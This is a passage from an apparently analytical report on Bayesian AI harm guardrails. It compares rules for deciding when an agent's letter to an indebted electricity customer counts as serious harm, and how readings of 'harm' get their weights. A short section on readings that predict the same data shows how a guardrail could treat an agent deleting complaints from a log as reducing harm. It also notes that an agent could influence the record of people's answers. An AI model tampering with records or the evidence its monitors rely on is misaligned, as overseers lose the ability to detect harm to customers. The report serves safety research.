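The two other results drop the assumption of independent data and allow several theories to make the same predictions. Both rely on the fact that, in Bayesian updating, 1 divided by the true theory's weight does not rise on average as data arrive. Bengio and colleagues compare this number to the price of a share that nobody can expect to profit from holding. If such a share had more than a 5% chance of ever rising twentyfold, a buyer could expect a profit by planning to sell when it did. So the chance that the true theory's weight ever falls below a twentieth of its prior is at most 5%. More generally, for any δ between 0 and 1, the weight stays at or above δ times the prior forever with probability at least 1 − δ.

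Proposition 4.3 turns this into an upper bound on the true harm probability. With probability at least 1 − δ, at all times and for all actions,

true harm probability ≤ (largest p(m) × h(m)) / (δ × prior of the true theory)

Suppose the company's guardrail started with priors of 0.4 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.2 for C, and the company wants the bound to hold with 95% probability, so δ = 0.05. The largest product is 0.045. If C is the intended reading, the bound is 0.045 / (0.05 × 0.2) = 4.5. If A or B is intended, it is 2.25. Since no probability exceeds 1, neither bound is informative. Even if the company accepted a 50% chance that the bound fails, the bound would be 0.45 when C is intended. The paper concedes that the bound can be far above 1 and recommends the candidate set instead.

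Proposition 4.5 applies to the candidate-set rule when α is smaller than δ times the prior of the true theory. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory is then always in the candidate set, so the highest harm probability in the set is never below the true one.

With δ = 0.05, α must be below 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02 if the company meant A or B, and below 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01 if it meant C. The candidate set includes C at any α up to 0.05, so a guardrail that satisfies the condition estimates the risk at 0.90 and blocks the warning, whichever reading the company meant. If the company meant A, the true probability of harm is 0.001, so the estimate is 900 times too high.

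The guardrail with α = 0.1 allowed the warning, but its guarantee is much weaker. For α to be below δ × 0.2, δ must be above 0.5, so if the company meant C, the proposition cannot exclude a failure rate of 50%. At α = 0.04, it still cannot exclude a failure rate of 20%.

The condition also depends on the prior of the true theory, which nobody knows. A developer who wants the guarantee to hold for every reading has to use the smallest prior on the list, and longer lists have smaller priors. If 100 readings start out equally probable, each has a prior of 0.01, and α must be below 0.0005 for δ = 0.05. A reading with a weight of 0.1% could then block an action. Uncertainty about facts lowers the threshold further, because the propositions apply to pairs of a world hypothesis and a reading, and each pair has a smaller prior than its reading.

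In return, the developer gets a guarantee that covers all times and all actions at once. This is valuable because a guardrail that was right about 95% of its letters on average might still be wrong about every letter that causes only distress. Under Proposition 4.5, the true reading has at most a 5% chance of ever dropping out of the candidate set. But if it does drop out, the guardrail can underestimate the harm of many letters in a row.

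The rule is also hard to carry out. Bengio and colleagues expect that finding the candidate set will be much harder than approximating the posterior, and they list the search for a cautious theory at run time as an open problem. In their simulation, a low α also made the guardrail reject almost every action.

### The log-odds rule

In 2026 Bengio and colleagues returned to averaging, but their guardrail measures the difference between acting and abstaining in log-odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a probability of 0.2 means odds of 0.25. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, so adding 1 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 2.7, and adding 2.3 multiplies them by about ten.

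Let P₁ be the average probability of harm if the system acts and P₀ the average if it abstains. The guardrail blocks the action if

log(P₁ / (1 − P₁)) − log(P₀ / (1 − P₀)) ≥ d

The paper calls the threshold α, but this report calls it d because it is unrelated to the α of the candidate set. The harmful event in this rule is that the customer suffers serious harm, whatever the cause. The rule accounts for whether the action causes the harm by comparing the action with abstaining.

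If the customer would otherwise be fine, P₀ might be 0.001. The warning raises the probability to 0.071, which multiplies the odds by about 76 and adds 4.3 to the log-odds. With d = 1, the guardrail blocks the warning. If debt collectors already call her every day and she would be just as distressed without the letter, P₀ might instead be 0.05. The warning then adds only about 0.4 to the log-odds, so the guardrail allows it.

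The following table compares the decisions:

| Rule | Result for the warning | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 0.071 | Allow |
| Any-reading, if C is plausible | 0.90 | Block |
| Any-reading, if C is not plausible | 0.10 | Allow |
| Weighted-maximum | 0.90 | Block |
| Candidate-set, α = 0.1 | 0.10 | Allow |
| Candidate-set, α = 0.04 | 0.90 | Block |
| Log-odds, P₀ = 0.001 | Rise of 4.3 | Block |
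| Log-odds, P₀ = 0.05 | Rise of 0.4 | Allow |

(The threshold is 0.2 for the first six rows and a rise of 1 for the last two.)

The log-odds rule uses the same average as the averaging rule, but an improbable reading can affect it strongly. Suppose the probability of harm is 0.001 if the agent abstains. The agent then proposes an action that is certain to cause harm under one reading, which has a weight of 0.01, and leaves the probability unchanged under the others. The new average is 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.001, or about 0.011. This is far below a threshold of 0.2, but the odds are 11 times as high as before, and the log-odds have risen by about 2.4.

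For a reading of weight u that predicts certain harm, and a baseline probability P₀, the rise is exactly

log(1 + u / ((1 − u) × P₀))

Whether the action is blocked therefore depends on how large the reading's weight is compared with the baseline risk. When d = 1 and the baseline is 0.001, a weight of less than 0.2% is enough to block it. When the baseline is 0.05, it takes a weight of about 8%.

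This is how the 2026 design can do without a separate step for checking interpretations. Bengio and colleagues argue that if the predictor has semantic coverage, a hazardous reading pushes the guardrail towards withholding the output "on its own". The formula does push in that direction, but the size of the push depends on the reading's weight, and semantic coverage sets no minimum for it. At a baseline of 0.001, a hazardous reading with a weight of 0.0005 would add only about 0.4.

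Limiting extreme probabilities can also remove most of the effect. Log-odds are infinite at probabilities of 0 and 1, so in the paper the guardrail raises any probability below a small number ε to ε before taking logarithms, and lowers any probability above 1 − ε to 1 − ε. The paper doesn't specify ε. If ε were 0.01, the guardrail would treat the baseline of 0.001 as 0.01, and the reading that added 2.4 would add only about 0.1. A developer has to set ε well below the baseline risk to keep the rule sensitive to improbable readings.

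The comparison with abstaining also has a limit. Bengio and colleagues assume that withholding an output is the conservative choice, and they note that otherwise the threshold needs a separate analysis. This assumption may not hold for the electricity company. If its billing system disconnects customers after ten days whether or not they have received a warning, withholding the letter is more dangerous than sending it. The log-odds rule would allow the letter because it lowers the risk. A weighted-maximum guardrail would block it based only on its harm probability of 0.90.

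The threshold d applies to one output at a time. If the agent sends ten messages and each adds 0.5 to the log-odds of harm left by the previous one, a guardrail with d = 1 allows all ten, though together they raise the probability of harm from 0.001 to about 0.13. The 2026 paper has a separate limit for the whole period of use, but a developer must still show that the limit on single outputs keeps the total within it.

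The rules that use a fixed threshold have the same difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* treats it as a general problem for public institutions, which cannot keep the probability of ever harming an innocent person below a fixed level. Any large criminal justice system will convict an innocent person. Likewise, if each warning has an independent 0.1% chance of leading to bodily injury, 1,000 warnings have a 63% chance of leading to at least one injury.

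### Safe on every reading

The more cautious rules allow an action only if it is safe enough on every reading that counts. Under supervaluationism, a vague claim is likewise true only if it is true on every acceptable way of making its words precise. If reading C is acceptable, "the warning does no serious harm" is probably not true in this sense, because the customer will probably be distressed.

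Supervaluationism is a theory of truth, however, and does not favour caution. If the customer suffers only distress, "the warning did serious harm" is not true on every reading either. A guardrail that blocked an action only when the claim of harm was true on every reading would be very permissive. Placing the burden of proof on the agent therefore needs a separate justification, such as a judgement that harm is worse than a needless refusal.

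Under supervaluationism, no acceptable reading is more correct than another, so there is also no reason to drop one. A Bayesian guardrail, however, can drop readings whose weights become too small.

Requiring safety on every reading can block all of an agent's options even when it is certain that one of them is safe. Suppose one reading of "serious harm" covers only financial loss and another covers only distress. Sending the warning will distress the customer but cost her nothing. If the agent stays silent, she will incur large fees but remain calm. Whichever reading the company meant, one of the options is safe. But neither is safe under both readings, so a guardrail that treated silence as an action would have to reject both. Supervaluationism has a well-known parallel, in which "either this loss is heavy or it is not" is true on every reading even when neither half is true on every reading.

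The main objection to supervaluationism is that "acceptable" is itself vague. If it is unclear where "heavy" stops applying, it is also unclear which ways of making "heavy" precise are acceptable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people are as uncertain about when twilight begins as they are about whether twilight belongs to day or night, so "borderline case" has borderline cases of its own.

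A guardrail needs a definite list of readings, though a philosopher may not. The candidate-set rule provides one, but it keeps reading C at α = 0.05 and drops it at α = 0.051, and nothing in the meaning of "serious harm" corresponds to that cutoff. Proposition 4.5 gives a reason to choose a low α, which is to limit the chance of dropping the true reading, but this reason applies only if there is a true reading.

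### Expected value and moral uncertainty

Averaging resembles maximising expected choiceworthiness, a leading proposal for how to act when one is unsure which moral theory is correct. An option's choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for it according to a theory. A person multiplies each option's choiceworthiness under each theory by the probability of that theory, adds up the products for each option, and chooses the option with the highest total.

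The averaging rule treats readings in the same way, with weights in place of the probabilities of theories and harm probabilities in place of choiceworthiness, and its justification is similar. Suppose that serious harm is five times as bad as blocking an action. Allowing an action is then better in expectation than blocking it exactly when the average probability of harm is below 0.2. Anyone who accepts that ratio and trusts the weights will do better on average with this rule than with any more cautious rule.

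The main objection is that different moral theories may not measure choiceworthiness on a common scale. Suppose someone can save five people by killing one and is undecided between utilitarianism, which recommends the killing, and a theory that forbids killing the innocent. To calculate expected choiceworthiness, this person must compare how bad four additional deaths are under utilitarianism with how bad breaking the prohibition is under the other theory. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, it is unclear what could make such a comparison correct or how anyone could know that it was.

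*Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness? (2018)* argues for maximizing expected choiceworthiness only when the theories under consideration can be compared with each other and each measures choiceworthiness on an interval scale, where the sizes of differences are meaningful. In *Acceptable risk under moral uncertainty*, van de Poel concludes that the approach is not appropriate for decisions about acceptable risk, both because theories cannot be compared and because its results lack justifiability.

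Averaging the harm probabilities still involves comparing harms across readings, even though every probability is a number between 0 and 1, because it treats whatever each reading counts as serious harm as equally bad. Since the readings are nested, the average for the warning can be split by outcome. Bodily injury counts under all three readings, so its combined weight is 1. Heavy financial loss without injury counts under B and C, with a combined weight of 0.30. Distress alone counts only under C, with a weight of 0.05. The guardrail therefore treats an 80% chance of distress alone as equivalent to a 4% chance of bodily injury.

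The figure of 0.05 measures how likely it is that the company meant "harm" to include distress, not how bad distress is. If the company later confirmed that it did, the figure would rise to 1 and the guardrail would treat a panic attack like a broken leg, even though the customer would feel no worse than before.

One response to the objection in moral philosophy is to find something the theories share, such as a kind of outcome they value equally, and use it to set the scale. This is easier for nested readings, because they all count bodily injury as serious harm. The company could use injury as the standard, state how bad financial loss and distress are compared with it, and have the guardrail average severity as well as probability. People would have to supply these comparisons, because the harm description doesn't contain them.

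The comparison with moral uncertainty is also limited, because maximising expected choiceworthiness compares all the available options and includes their benefits, whereas a guardrail usually assesses only the possible harm from one action. The guardrail's assessment therefore leaves out the benefit of the warning prompting the customer to apply for help with her bill.

The more cautious rules resemble positions in a seventeenth-century dispute among Catholic theologians. Jansenists held that people should avoid any action with even a small probability of being wrong, which is close to blocking an action if any reading condemns it. Some Jesuits held that an action was permissible if the principle allowing it was at least as probable as the one forbidding it. These Jesuits would have allowed the warning, since the readings under which its risk is acceptable have a combined weight of 0.95.

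Under a more recent proposal, My Favourite Theory, people follow the single theory they find most probable. The candidate-set rule works the same way when α = 1, because only the top-ranked reading remains. The guardrail would then estimate the risk of the warning at 0.001. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one objection to the proposal is that people who follow it can end up ignoring a 49% chance that an action is deeply wrong. Another is that the result depends on how people count theories. If they treat slightly different versions of a view as separate theories, a view that is popular overall may have no version with a high probability.

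Lowering α deals with the objection about ignored theories, but not with the problem of how readings are counted. Suppose a developer splits C into two readings that define "marked distress" slightly differently, each with a weight of 0.025 and a harm probability of 0.90. The average stays at 0.071. Under the weighted-maximum rule, each new reading has a product of 0.0225, which is below B's 0.025, so the guardrail selects B and allows the warning. Under the candidate-set rule with α = 0.04, both new readings drop out, and the guardrail again allows the warning. Vague words make such splits easy, because a developer can always draw the line in a slightly different place. Proposition 4.5 still holds after the split, but each new reading has half of C's prior, so the largest α that the guarantee permits also halves, from 0.01 to 0.005.

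## How the readings get their weights

In the example of the disconnection warning, the three readings of "serious harm" had weights of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. A guardrail can derive such weights from Bayes' rule by treating the wording as evidence of what its author meant:

weight of m ∝ P(m) × P(these words | the author meant m)

Suppose the guardrail starts with priors of 0.4 for reading A (bodily injury only), 0.4 for B (which adds heavy financial loss) and 0.2 for C (which also adds marked distress). Suppose also that 70% of authors who mean A would write "serious harm", compared with 25% of those who mean B and 10% of those who mean C, because most people who care about debt or distress mention them. Multiplying each prior by the matching percentage gives 0.28, 0.10 and 0.02. Dividing each result by their sum, 0.40, gives weights of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05.

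Only the ratios between the likelihoods affect the weights. Likelihoods of 7%, 2.5% and 1% would give the same weights, so the guardrail does not need the absolute probability of an exact sentence, though it still needs a model of how authors choose their words.

### Inverse reward design

Robotics has a worked-out precedent, in which the thing to be interpreted is a reward function instead of a sentence. A reward function is a formula that scores a robot's behaviour, and the robot looks for the behaviour with the highest score. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed that a robot should treat the function its designer wrote as evidence of what the designer wanted, and interpret it in light of the situations the designer had in mind.

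In one example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She tests it on maps of dirt and grass and writes a reward function that works well there. The robot later encounters lava, which Alice never considered, and it may drive into the lava if it takes her function literally.

The method assumes that designers tend to write functions that produce good behaviour in the training environment. Call the function Alice wrote the proxy, and let w be a candidate for the reward she really had in mind. Then

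P(proxy | w) ∝ exp(β × V)

where V is the average score, according to w, of the behaviour that the proxy produces in the training environment. The number β expresses how good Alice is at designing rewards. If β is 0, her choice of proxy reveals nothing, and if it is large, she almost always picks one of the best proxies available. Multiplying this likelihood by a prior over w gives the posterior.

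There was no lava in training, so V is the same whether w makes lava terrible, neutral or wonderful. Suppose the robot starts out thinking a lava cell is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or +10. It still thinks so after reading Alice's function, even if the function explicitly gives lava a score of 0.

A robot that maximises its expected reward under the posterior will still take the short cut through the lava, because the average value of lava is 0. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had the robot sample reward functions from the posterior and choose the route whose worst score across the sample was highest. When the sample includes a reward function that values lava at −10, the robot goes around it.

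Worst-case planning needs a reference point, because rewards are only meaningful relative to one another. If the robot arbitrarily sets the value of one option to zero under every reward function, it will choose that option unless another is better under all of them. The researchers tried several reference points, and the average behaviour from training worked best, though they expected the right choice to depend on the situation. The log-odds rule also needs a reference point, and uses abstaining.

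The tests used simulated grid maps and measured in how many runs the robot entered a lava cell. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. In the easier versions, the robot had either a separate indicator for each type of terrain or two sensors that agreed in training but disagreed about lava cells. In the harder versions, it received 50 numbers for each cell, with no indicator for lava, and the designer's function came only from samples of dirt, grass and target cells.

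When the designer had fitted the function directly to the 50 numbers, the robot that inferred the reward entered lava less often than the robot that took the proxy literally. Every method did much worse when a classifier first labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target. The literal robot did worse because the classifier was fairly likely to label at least one lava cell as a target. The robot that inferred the reward reasoned from behaviour planned on the classifier's labels, and this behaviour was harder to match with a reward based on the 50 numbers. A guardrail could have similar trouble if another component sorted outcomes into harm and no harm before the guardrail considered the different readings.

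The designers in these experiments were simulated, so the results do not show that real people choose reward functions, let alone words, as the formula assumes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also note that the robot avoids good surprises as well as bad ones. It would steer around a giant pot of gold, for example. The method fails if no candidate comes close to the true reward, and it assumes that a true reward exists. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, assumes that the designer knows this reward implicitly. For a harm description, the equivalent assumption is that the author had an intended reading.

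Applying the method to the electricity company suggests that the likelihoods of 0.7, 0.25 and 0.1 may be too far apart. Suppose the people who wrote the description were thinking only about engineers working in customers' homes, where the one realistic danger was injury. They would have been equally likely to write "serious harm" under any of the readings, so the wording is no evidence about whether "harm" includes debt or distress. The weights then stay at the priors of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and the warning's average harm probability rises from 0.071 to 0.22. This is above the threshold of 0.2, so even the averaging rule would block the warning.

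### How listeners infer meaning

Linguists have a closely related model for ordinary speech. The philosopher Paul Grice observed that people interpret a sentence by considering what the speaker could have said instead. Someone who hears that some of the apples are red usually concludes that not all of them are, since a speaker who meant all would have said so. The rational speech act model turns this reasoning into a calculation. *Bayesian Statistical Modeling with Predictors from LLMs* (2024) credits the model's present form to Frank and Goodman in 2012.

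*A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (2021) uses an example with three objects: a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. A speaker wants to pick out one of them with a single word, and says "blue". The model has three layers:

1. A literal listener considers only which objects the word fits, and so gives the blue square and the blue circle a probability of 1/2 each.
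2. A speaker prefers words that would lead the literal listener to the right object. For the blue circle, "circle" works every time and "blue" half the time, so in a simple version of the model the speaker says "blue" with probability 1/3. For the blue square, "blue" and "square" each work half the time, so the speaker says "blue" with probability 1/2.
3. A pragmatic listener applies Bayes' rule to this speaker. If the objects are equally likely beforehand, the probability of the blue square is (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/3), or 60%.

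A parameter, set to 1 in this calculation, controls how strongly the speaker prefers informative words. Raising it to 4 increases the probability of the blue square to 89%. At 0, the speaker picks at random among the true words, as *Probabilistic modeling of rational communication with conditionals* (2021) explains, and the probability returns to 50%. The parameter plays the same role as β does for Alice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare the reward designer to the speaker in such models.

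For a harm description, the readings replace the objects. The likelihood of "serious harm" under reading A then depends on which other phrases the author could have used. Suppose the company's lawyers routinely write "bodily injury" when they mean only bodily injury. An author who meant A would probably have used that phrase, so the likelihood for A might be 0.2 instead of 0.7. The weights become 0.40, 0.50 and 0.10, and the average harm probability doubles to 0.14.

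The model assumes a cooperative speaker who has one meaning in mind and wants the listener to find it. That assumption fits poorly when a committee chose "serious" because both sides could accept it, when a lawyer kept a clause vague to leave the company room to argue, or when someone pasted the sentence from another company's policy. In these cases the guardrail should treat the wording as weaker evidence, so the weights of the readings depend more on the priors.

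### Priors and description length

Bengio's proposals usually base a hypothesis's prior on its description length, the number of bits needed to write it down in some language. In his post on a cautious Scientist AI, he suggests a prior proportional to 2 to the power of −L, where L is the length, so each additional bit halves the prior. This is a version of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations.

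Such a prior can be extreme when applied directly to readings. Suppose adding "or heavy financial loss" to reading A to get reading B takes 20 bits. B's prior is then about a million times smaller than A's. With the original likelihoods, B's weight would be about one in three million, too small to affect any sensible decision rule, and C's would be even smaller.

Another language could produce the opposite problem. "The customer ends up worse off" is shorter than a careful statement of A, B or C, and it covers nearly everything an electricity company does to people who owe it money. If that reading has by far the highest prior, the guardrail will block most of the agent's letters. In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues call the choice of language an important question and leave it open.

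For theories about facts, a bad prior is usually temporary, because a simple but false theory makes wrong predictions and enough data will outweigh its advantage. But a simple reading of "harm" that nobody intended may never make a wrong prediction. There is also less reason to expect the intended reading to be simple, because people's ideas of harm have accumulated exceptions over time. The company probably does not mean to include losses a customer would have suffered anyway, or distress at a correct bill. Each exception makes the intended reading longer and so lowers its prior.

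Bengio's partial answer is to identify a theory that people have already written down by a reference, such as an encyclopedia entry, instead of spelling it out in full. Picking one entry from a library of a million takes about 20 bits, however long the entry is. If the library contains definitions corresponding to A, B and C, they would all have the same prior, regardless of how many exceptions they include. A reading that exists only in the minds of the company's staff would still have to be spelled out, though it could refer to entries for "debt" and "distress".

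Limited computing power can also distort the weights. In the same 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues expect a neural network to underestimate how well a theory fits the data when the theory's consequences take a lot of computation to work out, which favours theories that need less. If the same is true of readings, weight could shift from "marked distress" towards outcomes that are easier to calculate, such as a missed payment.

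### Evidence from the wider corpus

One sentence from the company is little evidence, but the predictor will also have seen the word "harm" in an enormous number of other texts. Bengio and colleagues (2026) rely on these texts to fix the meaning of statements that nobody can check directly, a process they call semantic anchoring. The predictor learns what a statement means from everything the statement helps to explain, including paraphrases, translations, contradictions, measurements, and claims by many authors in different fields and periods.

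The sentence "The loan ruined her, but she came to no serious harm" makes sense under A and contradicts itself under B. If people rarely write such sentences, and often describe financial ruin as serious harm, B explains their usage better. Even if each independent example of this usage is only 10% more probable under B than under A, 146 examples are enough to outweigh B's 20-bit disadvantage in the prior. Newspaper articles copied from the same agency report would count as only one example.

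Anchoring works well against bizarre readings. A predictor that took "serious harm" to mean "harm on a weekday" would need a special explanation for every text about a weekend accident. In the 2026 paper's terms, a hidden meaning that diverges from ordinary usage must fit the evidence well enough to offset its extra description length, and it will generally fail to fit all the related evidence.

The corpus is less helpful for choosing between readings that people actually use. Under A, B and C, a customer who dies has suffered serious harm, and one who is unharmed has not. The readings differ on whether debt and distress count, and people disagree about this too. An insurer, a doctor and a judge may each use the phrase consistently in a different way. Perfect knowledge of usage would establish how common each reading is among authors like the company's, but not which one this author held,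 so the corpus mostly provides a better prior.

Bengio and colleagues argue that the remaining mistakes about meaning should rarely be dangerous. For the kinds of harm they consider, a mistake is dangerous only if the predictor underestimates the risk in a coordinated way across many queries, and they expect few predictors to do so. This is less reassuring for a mistake about what "harm" covers, because a predictor that wrongly leaves out distress will underestimate the harm of every distressing letter without any further coincidence. They accept that a systematic misreading of this kind would be dangerous, but expect it to conflict with paraphrases and entailments. That is plausible for a reading such as "harm on a weekday", but reading A is a coherent way to use the word and may not produce such conflicts.

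### Clarifying documents and votes

The most direct remedy is to get more evidence from whoever wrote the description. For the disconnection warning, someone could ask the writer whether a panic attack would count. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected follow-up questions to the designer to be essential for dealing with badly specified rewards.

If the answer matches the author's original meaning 95% of the time, a "no" would lower the weight of C from 5% to about 0.3%. A "yes" would raise it to exactly 50%, because the alternatives were together 19 times as probable as C beforehand, and a "yes" is 19 times as probable if C is correct. The average harm probability would then be 0.46, and the averaging rule would block the warning. The choice of question also matters. Asking whether a ruinous loan counts as harm would help separate A from B, but the company tolerates the risk under both.

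The Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which Bengio suggests as a possible clarification, states that everyone has a right to a standard of living adequate for health and well-being. This supports readings of "harm" that include severe poverty, and so favours B over A, but it does not specify how much distress a company may cause while collecting a debt. The Declaration can itself be read in more than one way, so the guardrail also has to assign weights to those readings.

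Bengio also suggests a democratic process, which works differently from a clarification by the author. If customers vote that "serious harm" includes distress, the vote is weak evidence about what the company meant last year, but it may still settle what the guardrail should do, because it replaces the company's intention with the voters' decision. A guardrail that treated the vote only as more evidence about the company's intention could calculate that the company probably disagreed with the voters, and leave its behavior unchanged. The designers have to specify whose intention counts, and from what date.

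### Readings that predict the same data

If two readings of "harm" assign the same probability to everything the guardrail ever observes, data cannot favor one over the other. Each observation multiplies the ratio of their weights by 1, so that ratio stays equal to the ratio of their priors.

The Oracle paper's example of one theory about harm occurring and another about harm being recorded shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the electricity company's guardrail learns about harm from a complaints log. It assigns a prior of 0.6 to the theory that the log's entries show when customers are harmed, and 0.4 to the theory that they show only when the system records harm.

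While the log works, each harmed customer produces an entry and both theories predict it equally well, so after 10,000 letters the weights are still 0.6 and 0.4. Then the disk fills up. A customer has a panic attack and complains, but no entry is recorded. From other evidence, the first theory gave a 90% chance of an entry and so a 10% chance of none. The second theory takes the full disk into account and predicted with certainty that there would be no entry. The weight of the first theory, which is the one the company meant, falls to 13%. After a second lost complaint, it falls to about 1.5%.

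By then the guardrail gives almost all the weight to the reading that "harm" means an entry in the log. If the agent proposes to delete complaints from the log, the guardrail will classify the action as reducing harm.

Bengio and colleagues warn against expecting the correct theory to outweigh the theory about recording, even if the log never makes a mistake. A prior that favors shorter descriptions can reduce the correct theory's weight, because a database entry is easier to define than a harmed person. If the theory about recording is 10 bits shorter, its prior is 1,024 times as large, and the correct theory's weight stays just under 0.1% as long as the log is accurate.

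The proposed defence is to use the candidate-set rule with a very low cut-off, α. As α approaches 0, the probability that both theories remain in the set until the first recording failure approaches 1. If the correct theory also counts tampering with the log as harmful, the guardrail can block the first attempt. In the 10-bit example, α would have to be below 0.001. The defence applies only to the first failure, because afterwards the data no longer come from the correct theory and the guarantee no longer holds.

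The 2026 design reduces this particular risk. It would treat a log entry as a record that the system logged a complaint, and treat whether the customer suffered harm as a separate latent variable. The predictor could then use its other information about customers to infer harm that nobody logged. But it never observes harm directly, so it still needs evidence of what the word "harm" refers to.

The way people use the word "harm" can favor one reading over another when the readings disagree about a case and someone's words show how they would classify it. Hospital notes, letters and news reports describe many cases in which someone was hurt and the official record missed it. People call these cases harm, which favors the reading "harm" over "recorded harm". An answer from the company's own staff about such a case is stronger evidence, because it concerns what the company meant by the word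 and not just how people generally use it.

More text will not help distinguish the readings if they differ only in situations that nobody has encountered or discussed. Alice's robot has this problem when it first meets lava, and a guardrail is likely to have it too, because a capable agent may propose actions that nobody has tried before. Asking people about hypothetical cases can fill some of these gaps, provided that somebody thinks of the case and the agent cannot influence the answer. If the agent can influence the answer, a similar problem arises, because "the author meant yes" and "the author was recorded as saying yes" predict the same data until someone interferes with the record.

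### How the list of readings affects the result

The weights also depend on how finely a developer divides the readings. As the previous section showed, splitting reading C in two leaves the average unchanged but can make the candidate-set rule drop C. The same can happen to reading B. Suppose the developer replaces B with five variants, each with a weight of 0.05, that set slightly different limits for a "heavy" loss. Under each variant, the warning still leads to harm with probability 0.10.

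The average stays at 0.071, but under the candidate-set rule with α = 0.1, a reading ranked just below A now needs a weight of at least 0.1 × (0.70 + 0.05), or 0.075. Neither C nor any of the variants reaches this, so only A remains and the estimated risk drops from 0.10 to 0.001. Both figures are below the threshold of 0.2, but a company with a threshold of 0.05 would have blocked the warning before the split and allowed it afterwards. Four variants would have been enough to cause the drop.

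The formal guarantee also weakens, because each variant has a prior of only 0.08. To keep the chance of ever dropping the true variant to 5%, the developer would have to set α below 0.004, compared with 0.02 for the undivided B.

Splitting a reading into variants leaves the average unchanged only if the variants divide the original reading's prior among them. If a developer gives every reading the same prior, splitting one increases its total weight. With equal priors for A, B and C and the original likelihoods, the average harm probability is 0.11. Splitting C into five equally probable variants raises it to 0.33, and the averaging rule then blocks the warning it had allowed. Someone could therefore make the guardrail stricter by listing more definitions of distress.

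One repair is to merge equivalent readings. This is straightforward when two entries are just different wordings of the same reading, although the guardrail still has to recognise that they are the same. Bengio and colleagues note in the 2026 paper that the equivalence of two programs can be subtle and has to be learned. The variants of B are not strictly equivalent, but the guardrail could group readings that give similar harm probabilities for the action in question. The five variants would then form one group with a weight of 0.25, and the estimate would return to 0.10. The guarantee still holds if the guardrail uses the highest harm probability within each group, because the group containing the true reading weighs at least as much as that reading. However, the groups would differ from one action to the next, so an overseer could no longer review a single list in advance.

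Another repair avoids grouping by having the guardrail sort the readings from highest to lowest harm probability and add up their weights until the total reaches a set share, say 10%. Its estimate is the harm probability of the last reading added. For the warning, C contributes 5% and B, whether or not it is split into variants, takes the total past 10%, so the estimate is 0.10 either way. At a share of 5%, C alone is enough and the estimate is 0.90.

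This rule can also keep the Oracle paper's guarantee, provided that the share is no larger than δ times the prior of the true reading. With probability at least 1 − δ, the total then reaches the share by the time the guardrail gets to the true reading, so the estimate is not too low. The drawback is that improbable readings now add up, so twenty far-fetched readings with a weight of 0.5% each could block an action that the candidate-set rule would have allowed. Whether they should depends on whether there really is a 10% chance that the author meant one of them, or whoever drew up the list gave odd interpretations too much weight.

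## Whether language models can supply the readings and weights

The weights of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 for the electricity company's three readings are based on assumed priors and likelihoods. A working guardrail needs a component that lists the readings of "serious harm" and assigns each a weight. Bengio and colleagues plan to use existing language models for this in the short-term plan of their 2025 paper. They would train a model to turn a text into a probability distribution over sequences of logical statements, each written in ordinary language, and to turn the statements back into text.

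### From words to statements

A language model assigns probabilities to words. If asked what the disconnection warning did to the customer, it might give 10% to "She panicked", 8% to "She had a panic attack" and 5% to "It terrified her". None of these is the probability that she panicked, because the model splits that probability among many wordings and gives more to common ones. Whether she panicked doesn't depend on the wording, so the statement that she panicked can have a probability of its own.

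A guardrail can also multiply the probabilities of statements along a chain, which, as Bengio and colleagues point out, does not work for the words that express them. For the harm description, the chain could be:

1. The company meant "serious harm" to include bodily injury.
2. It also meant to include heavy financial loss.
3. It also meant to include marked distress.

Suppose the model assigns a probability of 1 to the first statement and 0.30 to the second. It assigns the third a probability of 1/6 if the second is true and 0 otherwise. Reading C requires all three statements to be true, so its weight is 1 × 0.30 × 1/6 = 0.05. Reading B requires the first two to be true and the third to be false, so its weight is 1 × 0.30 × 5/6 = 0.25. Reading A gets the remaining 0.70.

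The paper states the goal of this step but gives no procedure. For the related task of generating explanations, it suggests GFlowNets, a method for training a model to produce each item with a frequency proportional to its score. If a reading's score were its posterior probability, the guardrail could estimate the weights by counting how often the model produced each reading. Ordinary language models are not trained this way.

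The model can give a reading the wrong weight or leave it out. If it leaves out C, the weights of A and B become 0.74 and 0.26, and the warning's average harm probability drops from 0.071 to 0.027. Every rule with a fixed threshold of 0.2, even the most cautious, then allows the warning, because the rules use only the readings on the list.

### Listing the readings

Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, had models list up to five interpretations of a request, with an answer for each. One of their test sets, AMBROSIA, contains database requests. In "Show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget", for example, the budget may apply to both genres or only to thrillers. The model writes a database query for each reading, and the researchers run the queries and compare the results with the reference answers. The test set has 131 ambiguous requests,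 with an average of 2.3 valid answers each, and 309 unambiguous ones.

| Model | Ambiguous requests for which it found every valid answer | Share of its answers to unambiguous requests that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, prompted | 3.8% | 18.8% |
| Qwen3 235B Instruct, prompted | 18.3% | 57.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 14.5% | 51.8% |
| GPT-5.4 at high effort, prompted | 16.0% | 53.8% |
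| Qwen3 4B, specially trained | 74.1% | 74.7% |

Saparina and Lapata trained the last model by reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards some outputs more than others. The reward rose with the share of valid answers the model found for ambiguous requests, and fell with each spurious answer it gave to unambiguous ones. Raising GPT-5.4's reasoning effort from low to high was less effective than this training, increasing its score only from 8.4% to 16.0%.

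Missed readings probably explain most of the gap, though some of GPT-5.4's failures must come from faulty queries. GPT-5.4 found the right answer to 82% of the unambiguous requests. If it had the same independent chance of getting each reading of an ambiguous request right, it would still find every answer about 63% of the time (0.82 to the power of 2.3). GPT-5.4 dates from March 2026, and newer models may do better.

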